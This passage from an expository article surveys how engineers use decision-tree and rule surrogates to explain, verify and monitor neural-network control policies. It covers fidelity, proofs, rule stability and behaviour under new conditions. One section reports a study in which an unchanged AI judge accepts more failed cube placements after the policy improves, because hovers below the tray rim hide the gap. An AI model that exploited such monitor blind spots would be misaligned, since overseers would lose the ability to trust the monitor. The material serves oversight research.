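The researchers also tested whether the diagnoses were good enough to act on. Before a reading from the sensor diagnosed as faulty reached the network, the software either replaced it with the healthy value for that point in the stride or subtracted an estimated offset. The network stayed in control throughout. For comparison, they also diagnosed faults from the network's gradients, which measure how strongly its output responds to each input. Computing gradients requires access to the network's internals.

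| Source of the diagnosis | Faults identified (of 37) | Successful walks, Go2 (of 640) | Go1 (of 352) | ANYmal C (of 352) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 | 197 | 162 |
| Gait and separate shares | 27 | 429 | 305 | 265 |
| Boosted trees | 5 | 277 | 266 | 239 |
| Network's gradients | 33 | 408 | 319 | 283 |
| Faulty sensor known in advance | 37 | 451 | – | – |

On the Go2, the difference between 277 and 259 walks could easily be due to chance. The first surrogate's 429 walks came close to the 451 reached with the same repairs when the faulty sensor was already known. In a harder test, the software had to detect the fault during the walk before diagnosing it. The robot walked successfully 382 times in that test, and the software raised no false alarms in 64 episodes without a fault.

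One possible reason for the gap is that the R² scores come only from healthy runs, in which readings stay within their usual ranges. A tree's output stops changing once a reading passes the last threshold, while a share in the first surrogate keeps growing with the reading, so a large offset would stand out in the first surrogate but not in the tree. The experiment did not test this explanation. Ziegler and colleagues also caution that the two diagnoses treated different moments as abnormal, which makes it hard to say what caused the difference.

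The size of the advantage may not carry over to other settings. All the tests used one policy in simulation, and the researchers had chosen ten of the faults partly because their method did well on them in early trials. For nine of those ten, repair raised the number of successful walks from 92 to 219 out of 288. For the other eleven faults in the repair test, it raised the number from 167 to 210 out of 352. The methods also ranked differently on two other robots, the Go1 and the ANYmal C, where the network's gradients guided repairs better than the first surrogate did. Boosted trees helped on both robots, although the researchers had set up the trees differently there.

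Even so, one clear counterexample is enough to show that surrogates with equal R² can differ in usefulness. But the task in that example was to name a broken sensor when one was known or suspected to be broken. Predicting where a policy with healthy sensors will fail is a different problem, and the first surrogate might be no better at it than the second.

### Faithful to the network or to the task

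A surrogate can match a network's outputs closely and still predict actual outcomes much less accurately than the network does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) compared three models that predict medical insurance costs. A neural network reached an R² of 0.87 on the actual costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to the data reached 0.78. A second linear formula, fitted to imitate the network, reproduced 92 percent of the variation in the network's predictions but reached an R² of only 0.67 on the actual costs. The imitation missed the small part of the network's behaviour that made it more accurate than a simple formula.

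In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80 percent of homes by income and tested it on the top 10 percent. The network's typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927, while the surrogate's fidelity stayed at about 0.65. Fidelity could not reflect the larger error because its calculation does not include the actual prices. The surrogate also became more accurate than the network on these homes.

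Eshbaugh's models predict numbers and do not control anything, but the same reasoning applies to policies. A perfect copy of the delivery robot's network would make the same mistakes, but it would not show which actions were mistakes.

Engineers can still use copied rules to look for mistakes if they alter the rules and test the result. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules whose conditions can combine several features and whose actions are linear formulas. For the car in the valley, two such rules earned as much reward as the original policy. Across nine control tasks, surrogates that copied the policy's actions with less error did not always earn a larger share of its reward. The researchers attribute this to small deviations that build up over an episode.

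One way to look for weaknesses is to mirror a rule and let the mirrored version overrule the policy in the situations it covers. For the delivery robot, a rule for steering away from a kerb on the left would become a rule for a kerb on the right. If the robot does better with the mirrored rule, its network was handling right-hand kerbs badly. For a simulated swimming robot, this search found an improvement 61 percent of the time, and the best one raised the reward by 4.2 percent. The search found no improvements for an arm that reaches for a target.

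The evidence of a weakness here comes from running the altered policy, and the surrogate is only a source of changes to try. Mirroring works only where the task is symmetrical, and it cannot find a mistake that the network makes equally on both sides. Because the search measures reward, engineers would still have to check whether a 4 percent improvement means fewer falls or only a faster swim.

### What a proof about a tree covers

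A computer can sometimes prove that a tree is safe, which would be worth a great deal to an overseer if the proof also covered the network. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, show how such a proof works for a system whose physics is known:

1. Start with the whole set of possible starting states.
2. Split the set wherever it crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so that the tree takes a single action in each piece.
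3. For each piece, calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach before the next decision.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the time limit.

If none of these regions touches an unsafe state, the tree is safe from every starting state in the set, including between decisions. The researchers used this method to prove that a five-node tree keeps a pole balanced forever and that a 177-node tree flies a simulated quadrotor safely through a corridor. They obtained both trees by imitating neural networks, and they write that imitation "provides no correctness guarantees".

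The proof extends to the network if the network takes the same action as the tree at every state in R, the set of all states that the calculation found to be reachable. Each action then leads to another state in R, so the network never leaves R. Exact agreement is unrealistic for continuous actions, but engineers can instead repeat the proof with the tree's action allowed to vary by up to δ, and then show that the network's action is always within δ of the tree's. Both conditions must hold at every state in R. A fidelity score is an average over a sample of states, so even a very high score does not show that either condition holds.

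An average does limit how far the failure rates can differ, but only weakly. If the tree and the network start in the same state and meet the same random events, they behave identically until they first disagree. Their failure rates can therefore differ by no more than the chance of a disagreement during an episode:

|F_network − F_tree| ≤ Tε,

where T is the number of steps and ε is the share of steps in the network's own runs at which the tree would act differently. This holds whether or not the disagreements are independent. For 200 steps and 99 percent agreement, the limit is 2, which says nothing because two rates can never differ by more than 1. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, the engineers would need 99.995 percent agreement.

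In practice, the two can be much closer than this limit. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to networks that control groups of five to seven simulated drones. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9 percent of decisions, and episodes lasted up to 200 steps, so the limit would be 4.2 even for a single drone. Using a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of stated events, they found that the trees satisfied 16 of 18 requirements. When they simulated the original networks, the results differed from the calculated ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. For seven drones, the calculated risk of a collision was 0.41 percent and the simulated risk was 0.38 percent.

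Most of the disagreements were probably harmless. But the evidence that the networks were safe came from the simulations, which engineers could have run without fitting any trees. Each drone's tree also had at least 1,800 internal nodes, so it was no easier to read than many networks. For a small network, engineers may not need the tree for the proof either. Schilling and colleagues note that other researchers had already verified the quadrotor's network directly, although this took 10 to 59 minutes for each of 16 sets of starting states.

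### Replacing the network with the tree

If the tree itself controls the robot, a proof about the tree applies to the robot, and nobody has to check how well the tree matches a network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for this approach. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. If an explanation disagrees with the model 10 percent of the time, the user cannot tell when.

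Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that a simple model performs worse. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, yet three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. But Rudin's claim is strongest for data with a modest number of meaningful features. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage on raw data such as images, where they recommend networks with an interpretable structure. They also list interpretable reinforcement learning, the training of readable policies by trial and error, among ten open challenges. Both difficulties apply to a delivery robot that steers by camera.

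Results for tree policies depend heavily on the task. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 simpler copies of expert networks, including trees, linear formulas and smaller networks. The copies almost always matched the experts on classic problems such as balancing a pole, but the average copy did not match them on simulated robots and video games. Trees tended to do better than the other copies on the video games, but the policies there received the positions of objects, which are already meaningful features, instead of raw images.

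Part of the loss may come from copying the network rather than from using a tree. The best small tree for a task need not resemble the network at all, and *SPOT* (2025) points out that fitting recorded pairs of states and actions is not enough to find it. Several newer methods train the tree directly on the task. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced one, SYMPOL, which trains the same tree that people read. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL achieved significantly higher reward than other ways of learning tree policies on several control tasks.

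*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) reports that directly trained trees earned rewards about 2 percent higher than neural networks on a landing task and about 3 percent higher on a walking task, both with continuous actions. On a version of the landing task with a fixed list of actions, its tree had 32 leaves, while a VIPER tree with similar performance had more than 1,300. But each test in the smaller tree uses a weighted sum of several features, and Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found such trees harder to understand than ordinary ones.

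For very small trees, a computer can search for the best one. In *In Search of Trees*, Demirović, Schilling and Lukina search all trees of a given size whose thresholds come from a fixed list, skipping those that could not change any decision in the runs already recorded. This finds the best such tree for the chosen starting states, provided the system has no randomness. They add that small trees cannot control every system.

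When a tree replaces the network as the policy, its fidelity to the network no longer matters, but the overseer still has to find out where the tree fails. A five-node tree shows when the policy will push the cart left. Whether the pole falls also depends on the pole's length and weight, so Schilling and colleagues had to calculate the reachable states. Engineers therefore need a proof or a record of failures for a tree policy too, and they may accept a weaker policy to get the proof.

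Suppose the network fails on 2 percent of deliveries, and on 1.2 percent of those the failure rules do not flag. A decision tree fails on 4 percent, but the engineers can prove that it never tips over on slopes below 8 degrees. If most of the town is flat, the company could use the tree there and send a van up the hills. The streets would be safer than with the network, as long as the proof's model of the robot and the ground is accurate.

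## Would fitting the rules again give the same rules?

Engineers usually fit a set of rules more than once, after they collect more episodes, correct the simulator or hand the log to a colleague. If the second set has different conditions although the policy has not changed, an overseer who relied on the first set would want to know how much of it came from the policy and how much from the particular episodes in the log.

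### How a near-tie changes a whole tree

CART and similar algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose the best-scoring split at each node and never reconsider it. Suppose the delivery robot tipped over in 40 of 2,000 logged episodes. A test for slopes above 8 degrees picks out 400 episodes, including 32 of the tip-overs, and a test for high motor current also picks out 400, including 31. The slope test scores 0.0374 and the current test 0.0375 on the impurity 2p(1 − p), averaged over the two groups and weighted by group size. Lower is better, so slope goes at the root. If two episodes had ended differently, current could have gone there instead.

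Every split below the root depends on that choice. If the tree splits first on slope, load is an obvious next test. If it splits first on motor current, load may add little, because a heavy load already raises the current, and the algorithm might test for wet ground instead. The first tree would then give a rule about steep slopes and heavy loads, and the second would give one about high current and wet ground. A reader could easily take these for two different weaknesses.

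In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) attribute this instability to cases where many models predict almost equally well, so that a small difference in the data changes which one is chosen. Leo Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect.

### Drawing samples until the choice holds

Engineers who fit an action surrogate can query the network as often as they like, and more samples make near-ties easier to settle. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, worked out how many samples each split needs. Like active sampling, their method draws fresh inputs for every branch, but it lets the closeness of the contest decide how many:

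1. Generate inputs that belong to the node by adding a little random noise to the training examples that reach it, and label them with the black-box model.
2. Score all the candidate splits, and compare the best one with each of its rivals.
3. Estimate the chance that a fresh sample of the same size would reverse each comparison, and add these chances together.
4. If the total is above a chosen limit α, draw more samples and return to step 2. Otherwise, make the split and move on to the next node.

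Let d be the difference between the scores of two splits, n the number of samples, and σ a measure of how much the difference varies from one sample to the next. The chance of a reversal is then approximately

P(Z > d√n / (σ√2)),

where Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. The √2 is there because the first sample and the fresh one both contain random error. To bring the chance below α, the engineers need a sample of size

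n′ > 2z²σ²/d²,

where z is the value that Z exceeds with probability α (about 1.64 for 5 percent).

Suppose σ is 0.3 and the best split leads by 0.01. With 1,000 samples, a fresh sample would reverse the choice about 23 percent of the time. Reducing this to 5 percent takes about 4,900 samples. If the lead were 0.001, it would take about 490,000, because a lead one-tenth as large needs a hundred times as many samples. No sample size can settle an exact tie, so the method stops at a maximum sample size and takes whichever split is ahead.

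Zhou, Zhou and Hooker used random forests as the black box. A random forest combines the votes of many trees and is too large to read. The method would work the same way for a neural network. In a simulation with five features, they fitted 100 trees to the same forest. All 100 had the same structure only when the method could draw up to a million samples per split. Raising that limit from 10,000 to a million barely changed how often the trees agreed with the forest, which was about 95 percent of the time.

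They then fitted 100 trees to a forest for each of eight real datasets, with up to 500,000 samples per split. For comparison, they fitted another 100 trees using a fixed sample nine times the size of the training data. They counted two trees as the same only if all the features and thresholds matched.

| Dataset | Different trees, fixed sample | Different trees, adaptive sample | Copies of the most common adaptive tree |
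|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-model crashes | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

With a fixed sample, almost every repetition gave a new tree. On the four datasets with only two possible answers, the two kinds of tree did not differ significantly in fidelity, which is how often they agreed with the forest. An overseer could therefore see the same fidelity score in a hundred repetitions, each with a different tree.

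Adaptive sampling helped on all eight datasets, but some splits on the depression data needed the full 500,000 samples, even though the data came from only 836 patients. The method controls the risk at each split, not for the tree as a whole. A tree with six layers has up to 31 splits. If each had a 95 percent chance of coming out the same, and the chances were independent, the whole tree would come out the same only about 20 percent of the time.

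Failure surrogates are harder to stabilise because running the system can be slow. For the slow system that Jodat and colleagues tested, 500,000 runs would take more than four years on one computer. Engineers could instead train a large model on the log to predict failures, then query it. The climate example in the table does this with a forest trained on 400 recorded runs of a climate simulation, some of which had crashed. But the 86 matching trees show only that the description of that forest is stable. Another 400 runs might have produced a different forest, and Zhou, Zhou and Hooker did not test whether that would change the tree.

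### Where stabilising failed

Four years later, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, tried approximation trees again on two medical datasets, with at most 100,000 samples. They counted two trees as the same if both used the same features in the same places, even if the thresholds differed. On mammography data, one structure appeared in 80 of 100 repetitions and another in the remaining 20. On breast cancer data, the four most common structures appeared only 14, 12, 10 and 7 times.

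This result was far worse than the 69 matching trees of 2018, even though the new definition of "same" was more lenient. The smaller maximum sample probably contributed, and the 2022 experiment also generated its samples with a different amount of noise. The researchers also suspect that the method cannot properly control the combined risk of all the choices, because each split depends on the ones above it.

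Their own method compares whole trees instead of single splits. It fits 100 candidate trees to separate generated samples, groups them by structure, and picks the best-fitting tree from each group. It then applies the same reversal formula to the differences in fit between these trees, and enlarges the sample until the best-fitting tree overall is unlikely to change. The most common structure's appearances in 100 rose from 11 to 94 for breast cancer and from 44 to 100 for mammography.

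These trees had at most three levels of tests. With seven levels, the method did not seem to make the breast cancer trees any more stable, because too many different trees fitted almost equally well. The most common shallow tree tests the radius of the cell nuclei first, and the second most common tests their perimeter first. These two trees fit almost equally well because the radius and perimeter of a roughly round nucleus contain almost the same information. Removing one of these measurements might improve stability more than a much larger sample would.

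Bastani and colleagues measured this more finely by comparing trees node by node. They extracted ten trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and calculated how often two trees had the same feature and threshold at the same position. With 2,000 samples per split, 52 percent of the nodes matched, compared with 22 percent for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures rose to only 67 and 25 percent.

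Their theorem that repeated fits converge doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that every node has a unique best split and guarantees only that the trees' predictions will come to agree.

### The same wording or the same region

Two trees can look different and still flag the same cases. One might test slope and then load, and the other load and then slope, yet both can predict failure for exactly the steep, heavy trips. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) shows that such pairs can still mislead people. In its example, the answer is "yes" only if two equally common conditions both hold. A standard importance score rates whichever condition the tree tests second as twice as important as the other, so reversing the order reverses the ranking. The paper's remedy is to rewrite each tree as a minimal list of "and" rules joined by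 "or", which is the same for all trees that make the same predictions.

Fitting a rule again can change its threshold or the feature it uses. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) separates the stability of the chosen feature from the stability of the threshold once the feature is fixed. If repeated fits always choose slope, with limits between 7.6 and 8.4 degrees, an overseer can treat the limit as a measurement with some error. If half of them choose motor current instead, the overseer has two different explanations of the failures.

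Bertsimas and Digalakis define a distance between trees that reflects this distinction. They match the paths of one tree with those of the other and add up the differences between their limits on each feature, plus a penalty if the predictions differ. A shift from 8 to 8.4 degrees adds very little. In six medical applications, choosing trees for stability by this measure improved stability by 38 percent on average and reduced predictive power by 4.6 percent.

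A stricter measure counts only identical rules. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, used it to compare three methods, each of which fitted nine rules to each of five training portions of a galaxy dataset. RuleFit, which selects rules for accuracy, reached an average R² of 0.85 on held-out data, but none of its rules appeared all five times. SIRUS, which selects rules that recur often, had two rules that did and an R² of 0.74. Their own method, MOSS, weighs both aims and had four such rules and an R² of 0.83. Accuracy and stable wording can therefore conflict, but much less than the results of the first two methods suggest. Even with MOSS, more than half of the nine rules did not appear all five times.

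To compare the regions that two rules mark, engineers can run both on the same set of cases. If A is the set of cases flagged by the first rule and B the set flagged by the second, their overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of cases that both rules flag divided by the number that at least one of them flags. It is 1 if they flag the same cases and 0 if they have none in common.

Overlap is more informative than simple agreement when failures are rare. Suppose two rules each flag 100 of 10,000 deliveries. If they flag no deliveries in common, they still agree on 98 percent of all deliveries, but their overlap is 0. If they share 80 flagged deliveries, agreement is 99.6 percent and the overlap is 80/120, or about 0.67. The cases used to compare the rules still have to be realistic, because overlap, like fidelity, depends on the evaluation distribution.

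Repeated fits also show which methods give more dependable regions. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) compared four ways of building surrogate trees and measured their stability with the Rand index, which is based on whether two trees group the same pairs of cases together. SLIM and GUIDE fitted well in most simulations but were often less stable than the other two methods, and in some scenarios their trees varied greatly in size.

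### Speed or stopping distance?

Suppose a driverless van drives towards an obstacle in each of 10,000 test runs, and its sensors detect the obstacle from 45 metres away. The van crashes if it needs more than 45 metres to stop. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its braking rate. With good brakes, a is 4.44 m/s², so the van needs 45 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

The log therefore supports two rules equally well. "The van fails above 20 m/s" and "the van fails if its stopping distance is above 45 metres" both flag exactly the 200 runs that crashed, so their overlap is 1 and both have perfect precision and recall. The algorithm has to break the tie, perhaps by taking whichever feature comes first in the file. Any number of further runs with the same brakes would leave the rules tied.

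Now suppose the brakes wear until the van slows by only 3.6 m/s each second. It then needs 45 metres to stop from 18 m/s. If another 300 runs have speeds between 18 and 20 m/s, the speed rule still flags 200 runs, but the stopping-distance rule flags 500. The overlap falls to 200/500, or 0.4. All 500 runs end in a crash, so the speed rule's recall drops from 100 to 40 percent, although neither the rule nor the van's policy has changed.

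Real data rarely contain an exact tie like this one, but they often contain a very large number of near-ties. McTavish and colleagues counted every tree with up to three levels of tests that scored within 0.02 of the best, where the score is the error rate plus 0.01 for each leaf. A tree could therefore get two more cases in a hundred wrong than the best tree, or have two more leaves, and still be counted.

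| Dataset | Near-best trees (average) | Trees with different logic |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 4,657 |
| COMPAS (repeat arrests) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Coupon use | 666 | 55 |

Most of these trees had the same logic as others, written in a different form, but thousands with different logic remained for breast cancer and COMPAS. Some of those may still give the same answer for every recorded patient or defendant and differ only on combinations of features not in the data. If an algorithm returns one of 4,657 nearly equally good trees, readers cannot take the features in that tree to be the causes of the outcome. Burger's local surrogates for census records had the same weakness.

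In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared twelve methods of describing forests and found related gaps. In one simulation, the method that best matched the forest's predictions relied on noticeably different variables than the forest did. Their comparison covers 67 real datasets, but they leave the stability of the explanations to future work.

Policies can also differ in this way. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ internally, for example in how much weight they give each feature. Suppose one van's network relies on the speedometer and another's on an estimate of stopping distance, and both drive identically in every test. A tree fitted to their actions could not show which network is which. Engineers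 would have to look inside the networks or find conditions in which they behave differently.

### When the wording matters

The cause of a failure may not matter for a handover. If the software calls a remote driver whenever the rule matches, it will call at the same moments with either of the van's rules, as long as the brakes stay as they were in the tests. An overseer who required every fit to produce identical wording would reject rules that work equally well. The same applies to a temporary limit on use, provided somebody checks the brakes.

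The wording matters more when engineers use a rule to choose a repair. The speed rule suggests a lower speed limit, while the stopping-distance rule also suggests better brakes or longer-range sensors. Changes in the rules also matter to the people who use them. Bertsimas and Digalakis describe a physician whose decision tree changes noticeably whenever new patients join the data, and they expect these changes to discourage the physician from using the tree.

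However, getting the same rule from every fit does not show that the rule is right. Suppose the van's log contains measured speeds but only rough estimates of stopping distance. Speed then separates the crashes slightly better than stopping distance does, and with enough runs the algorithm will choose it nearly every time. A hundred fits could all give "above 20 m/s", and all of them would miss the same crashes once the brakes wore down.

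A rule can also be stable because it is too simple. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) gives the example of a tree with a single test, which may have the same split for every version of the training data but still be inaccurate if it takes three levels to fit the data. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, write that the usual simple local surrogates offer some stability but can miss curved decision boundaries. Their stability score compares the feature weights from repeated explanations of the same case, so a surrogate that gave the same wrong weights every time would get a perfect score.

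The delivery robot's engineers can check their rule without any new episodes. They draw 2,000 episodes at random from the log, allowing repeats, fit the rule again, and do this a hundred times. Then they count how often each feature appears and measure how much the fitted rules overlap in the trips they flag, using a separate set of trips. If the rules flag mostly the same trips but use different features, this suggests that several features carry the same information in this log. Low overlap means the log contains too few failures to determine the region where the policy fails. The trips that only some of the rules flag are then good candidates for the next tests.

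If two rules fit equally well, an overseer who mainly worries about missing failures can act when either rule matches. For the van, this adds no false alarms while the brakes are good, because both rules flag the same 200 runs. With worn brakes, it catches all 500 crashes. But this approach works only if the engineers keep the second rule, and a tree algorithm normally outputs only one rule.

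## Do the rules still hold in situations they were not fitted on?

The van's two rules flagged the same 200 runs until the brakes wore down, and then the speed rule missed 300 crashes. The engineers could not have foreseen this from the log, because every logged run had good brakes. Logs can also be a poor guide when the policy has never entered some states, or when engineers retrain the policy and keep the old rules.

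### Places the policy avoids

A network that controls a pendulum well swings it upright quickly and holds it there, so its log consists mostly of nearly identical upright states and contains little about what the network would do in other states. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues fitted trees to logs of this kind in *Sample-based Rule Extraction for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Trees with three levels of tests matched the network at balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley, but on the pendulum, trees of any reasonable depth performed worse than the network.

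A follow-up study by Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, traced such failures to two faults in the logs. The upright states outnumber the states in which the choice of action matters, and the states that the network has learned to avoid are missing. The researchers compared three ways of collecting about 30,000 examples:

- **Logged episodes.** The network controls the system, and the tree learns from the states it visits.
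- **Random points.** The researchers take the range of each feature in the log and widen it at both ends by 1.5 times the spread of the middle half of the values. They then draw random states from the resulting box and ask the network what it would do in each.
- **Iteration.** They fit a tree to 20,000 logged states and let it control the system. The network labels 1,000 of the states the tree reaches, and they refit the tree and repeat.

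Iteration closely resembles DAGGER, and the half-trained tree's mistakes provide the states missing from the log. The table gives the depth of the shallowest tree that solved each task. These trees are oblique, meaning each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

| Task | Logged episodes | Random points | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 1 | over 10 | 1 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 1 | 1 |
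| Swinging up a pole on a cart | over 10 | over 10 | 7 |
| Landing a spacecraft | over 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Car in a valley, three actions | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Car in a valley, continuous action | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 |
| Pendulum | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Only iteration solved all seven tasks, but it took about ten times as long as fitting to logged episodes. With ordinary single-feature trees, iteration helped only on the pendulum, where it cut the depth needed from over 10 to 7. Better data could not make up for tests that fit the boundary badly, and most published failure rules use such tests.

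Random points can include impossible states. They also led the trees to copy needlessly complicated behaviour that the car's network had learned in states it never reaches.

Engelhardt and colleagues consider it a strength of trees that they extend smoothly into unknown regions, whereas a network may act differently at two neighbouring points. This makes a tree's answer easy to predict, but the answer may still be wrong. If the steepest street in the delivery robot's log has a slope of 12 degrees, the leaf for slopes above 8 degrees also covers a 30-degree ramp, even though no episode supports its prediction there.

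To fit a failure surrogate, engineers also need to know what happens when episodes start in states the policy avoids. If the delivery robot always keeps away from the kerb, its log contains no falls from the kerb, so a tree fitted to that log may still predict success after a pedestrian pushes the robot to the edge. The engineers can check the tree's prediction by starting simulated episodes at the edge.

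### New conditions

A surrogate can also go wrong on new inputs that the network handles well. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. These models use attention, which assigns weights that determine how much each earlier symbol counts towards a prediction. The researchers simplified the attention in three ways. They kept only the main directions of variation in the numbers used to compute these weights, replaced those numbers with the nearest of a few typical values, or put all the weight on the highest-scoring symbol. They used 1,000 training strings to find the directions and typical values.

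The simplified model with only four directions made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100 percent of strings with familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On strings nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75 percent of the time. A version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Anyone relying on these simplified models would have underestimated the original. A version that put all the weight on one symbol would have led them to overestimate it, because that version was slightly more accurate than the original on deep nesting.

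The researchers found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code, which they trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The mismatch grew most when the model had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier name. Simplifying one part of the attention reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 percent for Java and as little as 61 percent for the new languages. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues to which bracket comes next.

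Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the features that stand out most in the fitting data and loses weaker ones that matter elsewhere. Limiting the size of a tree could have the same effect. If a test for wet leaves corrects only three of 2,000 summer trips, a small tree fitted on those trips would probably leave it out, though the test might correct hundreds in autumn. The evidence for failure rules is indirect, because these experiments changed one component at a time inside small models, but they do show that a surrogate can err in either direction under new conditions.

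Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, in a small test network, the mismatch between a fixed explanation and the network grew steadily as the inputs moved away from the fitting data. It also reports that adapting the explanation to the shift kept the mismatch near zero.

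Fidelity under new conditions is also a poor guide to the network's accuracy there. For the richest tenth of Californian homes, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate kept its fidelity while the network's error nearly doubled. For the poorest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289, but the network's error rose only from 0.519 to 0.548.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. In the training data, a network could succeed either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by counting opening and closing brackets. All the networks were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, but they behaved differently on strings where the two rules disagree. Each network's attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule it would follow on the new ones.

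However, a quarter of the attention units of one type changed their behaviour on the new strings. Some one-layer networks judged new strings by their first symbol alone. This shortcut gets half of the unbalanced familiar strings wrong, so the networks could not have relied on it for familiar strings. A rule fitted to their behaviour on familiar strings would therefore not have revealed it. The predictions also came from comparing many networks whose behaviour on new strings was known, whereas an overseer usually has one policy.

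### Old rules for a retrained policy

Successful retraining can make a rule obsolete, because the policy stops failing in most of the cases the rule describes. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers retrain it on the cases that their narrow rules flag. In the earlier test of 10,000 runs, those rules flagged 100 runs, including 80 of the 200 failures. After retraining, only 8 of the flagged runs fail, but the 120 failures the rules missed remain. Total failures fall from 200 to 128, while the rules' recall drops from 40 percent to about 6 percent and their precision from 80 percent to 8 percent.

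In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in a fixed AI judge. A simulated robot arm placed a cube in a tray, and the judge decided from a picture whether the arm had succeeded. One common failure was a "hover", in which the arm still held the cube above the tray floor. The arm learned only from attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the judge's mistakes did not affect the arm's training.

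| | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepts as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that end in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

With learning, a larger share of hovers were below the rim of the tray, which can hide the gap under the cube. The judge accepted 82 of these 91 hovers, but only 4 of the 84 at or above the rim. An earlier check had found no blind spot in this setting because all its hovers were above the rim. The policy was a scripted controller with a few adjustable settings, so a neural network might change differently. Even so, the experiment shows that an unchanged monitor can miss a larger share of failures after the policy changes. Guan and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on the current policy's failures and keeping some test cases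 close to the boundary of success.

An update can also create failures called negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new classifier can make fewer errors overall and still fail on inputs that the old one got right. For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates of more than 60 percent in the worst cases, and more flips when the overall improvement was small. Some of the high rates come from summarising, where small changes in a summary's score can count as flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general signal for predicting which cases an update will break.

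Further training can make a driving policy worse overall. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving*, first trained policies to imitate recorded drives and then refined them by trial and error. Adding other high-scoring paths to the imitation stage raised one policy's benchmark score to 87.2, but the second stage lowered it to 85.8. When the added paths were chosen to suit the policy, the score rose to 91.1. Their full method recovered 440 of the 658 scenes that initially failed, 73 more than a standard method. This count excludes scenes the initial policy had handled, so it does not include any new failures there.

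Later changes to a policy can also undo a repair. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) improves a software agent by repeatedly updating its harness, the instructions and code around its language model. One task was to cancel certain calendar events, replace some of them and ask about the rest. In a comparison version that tracked 75 scenarios separately, an update at iteration 31 fixed the agent's failure on this task, but later updates undid the fix. For robot arms, *RoboMD* (2024) found that retraining on all the selected failures together worked better than retraining on one subset after another.

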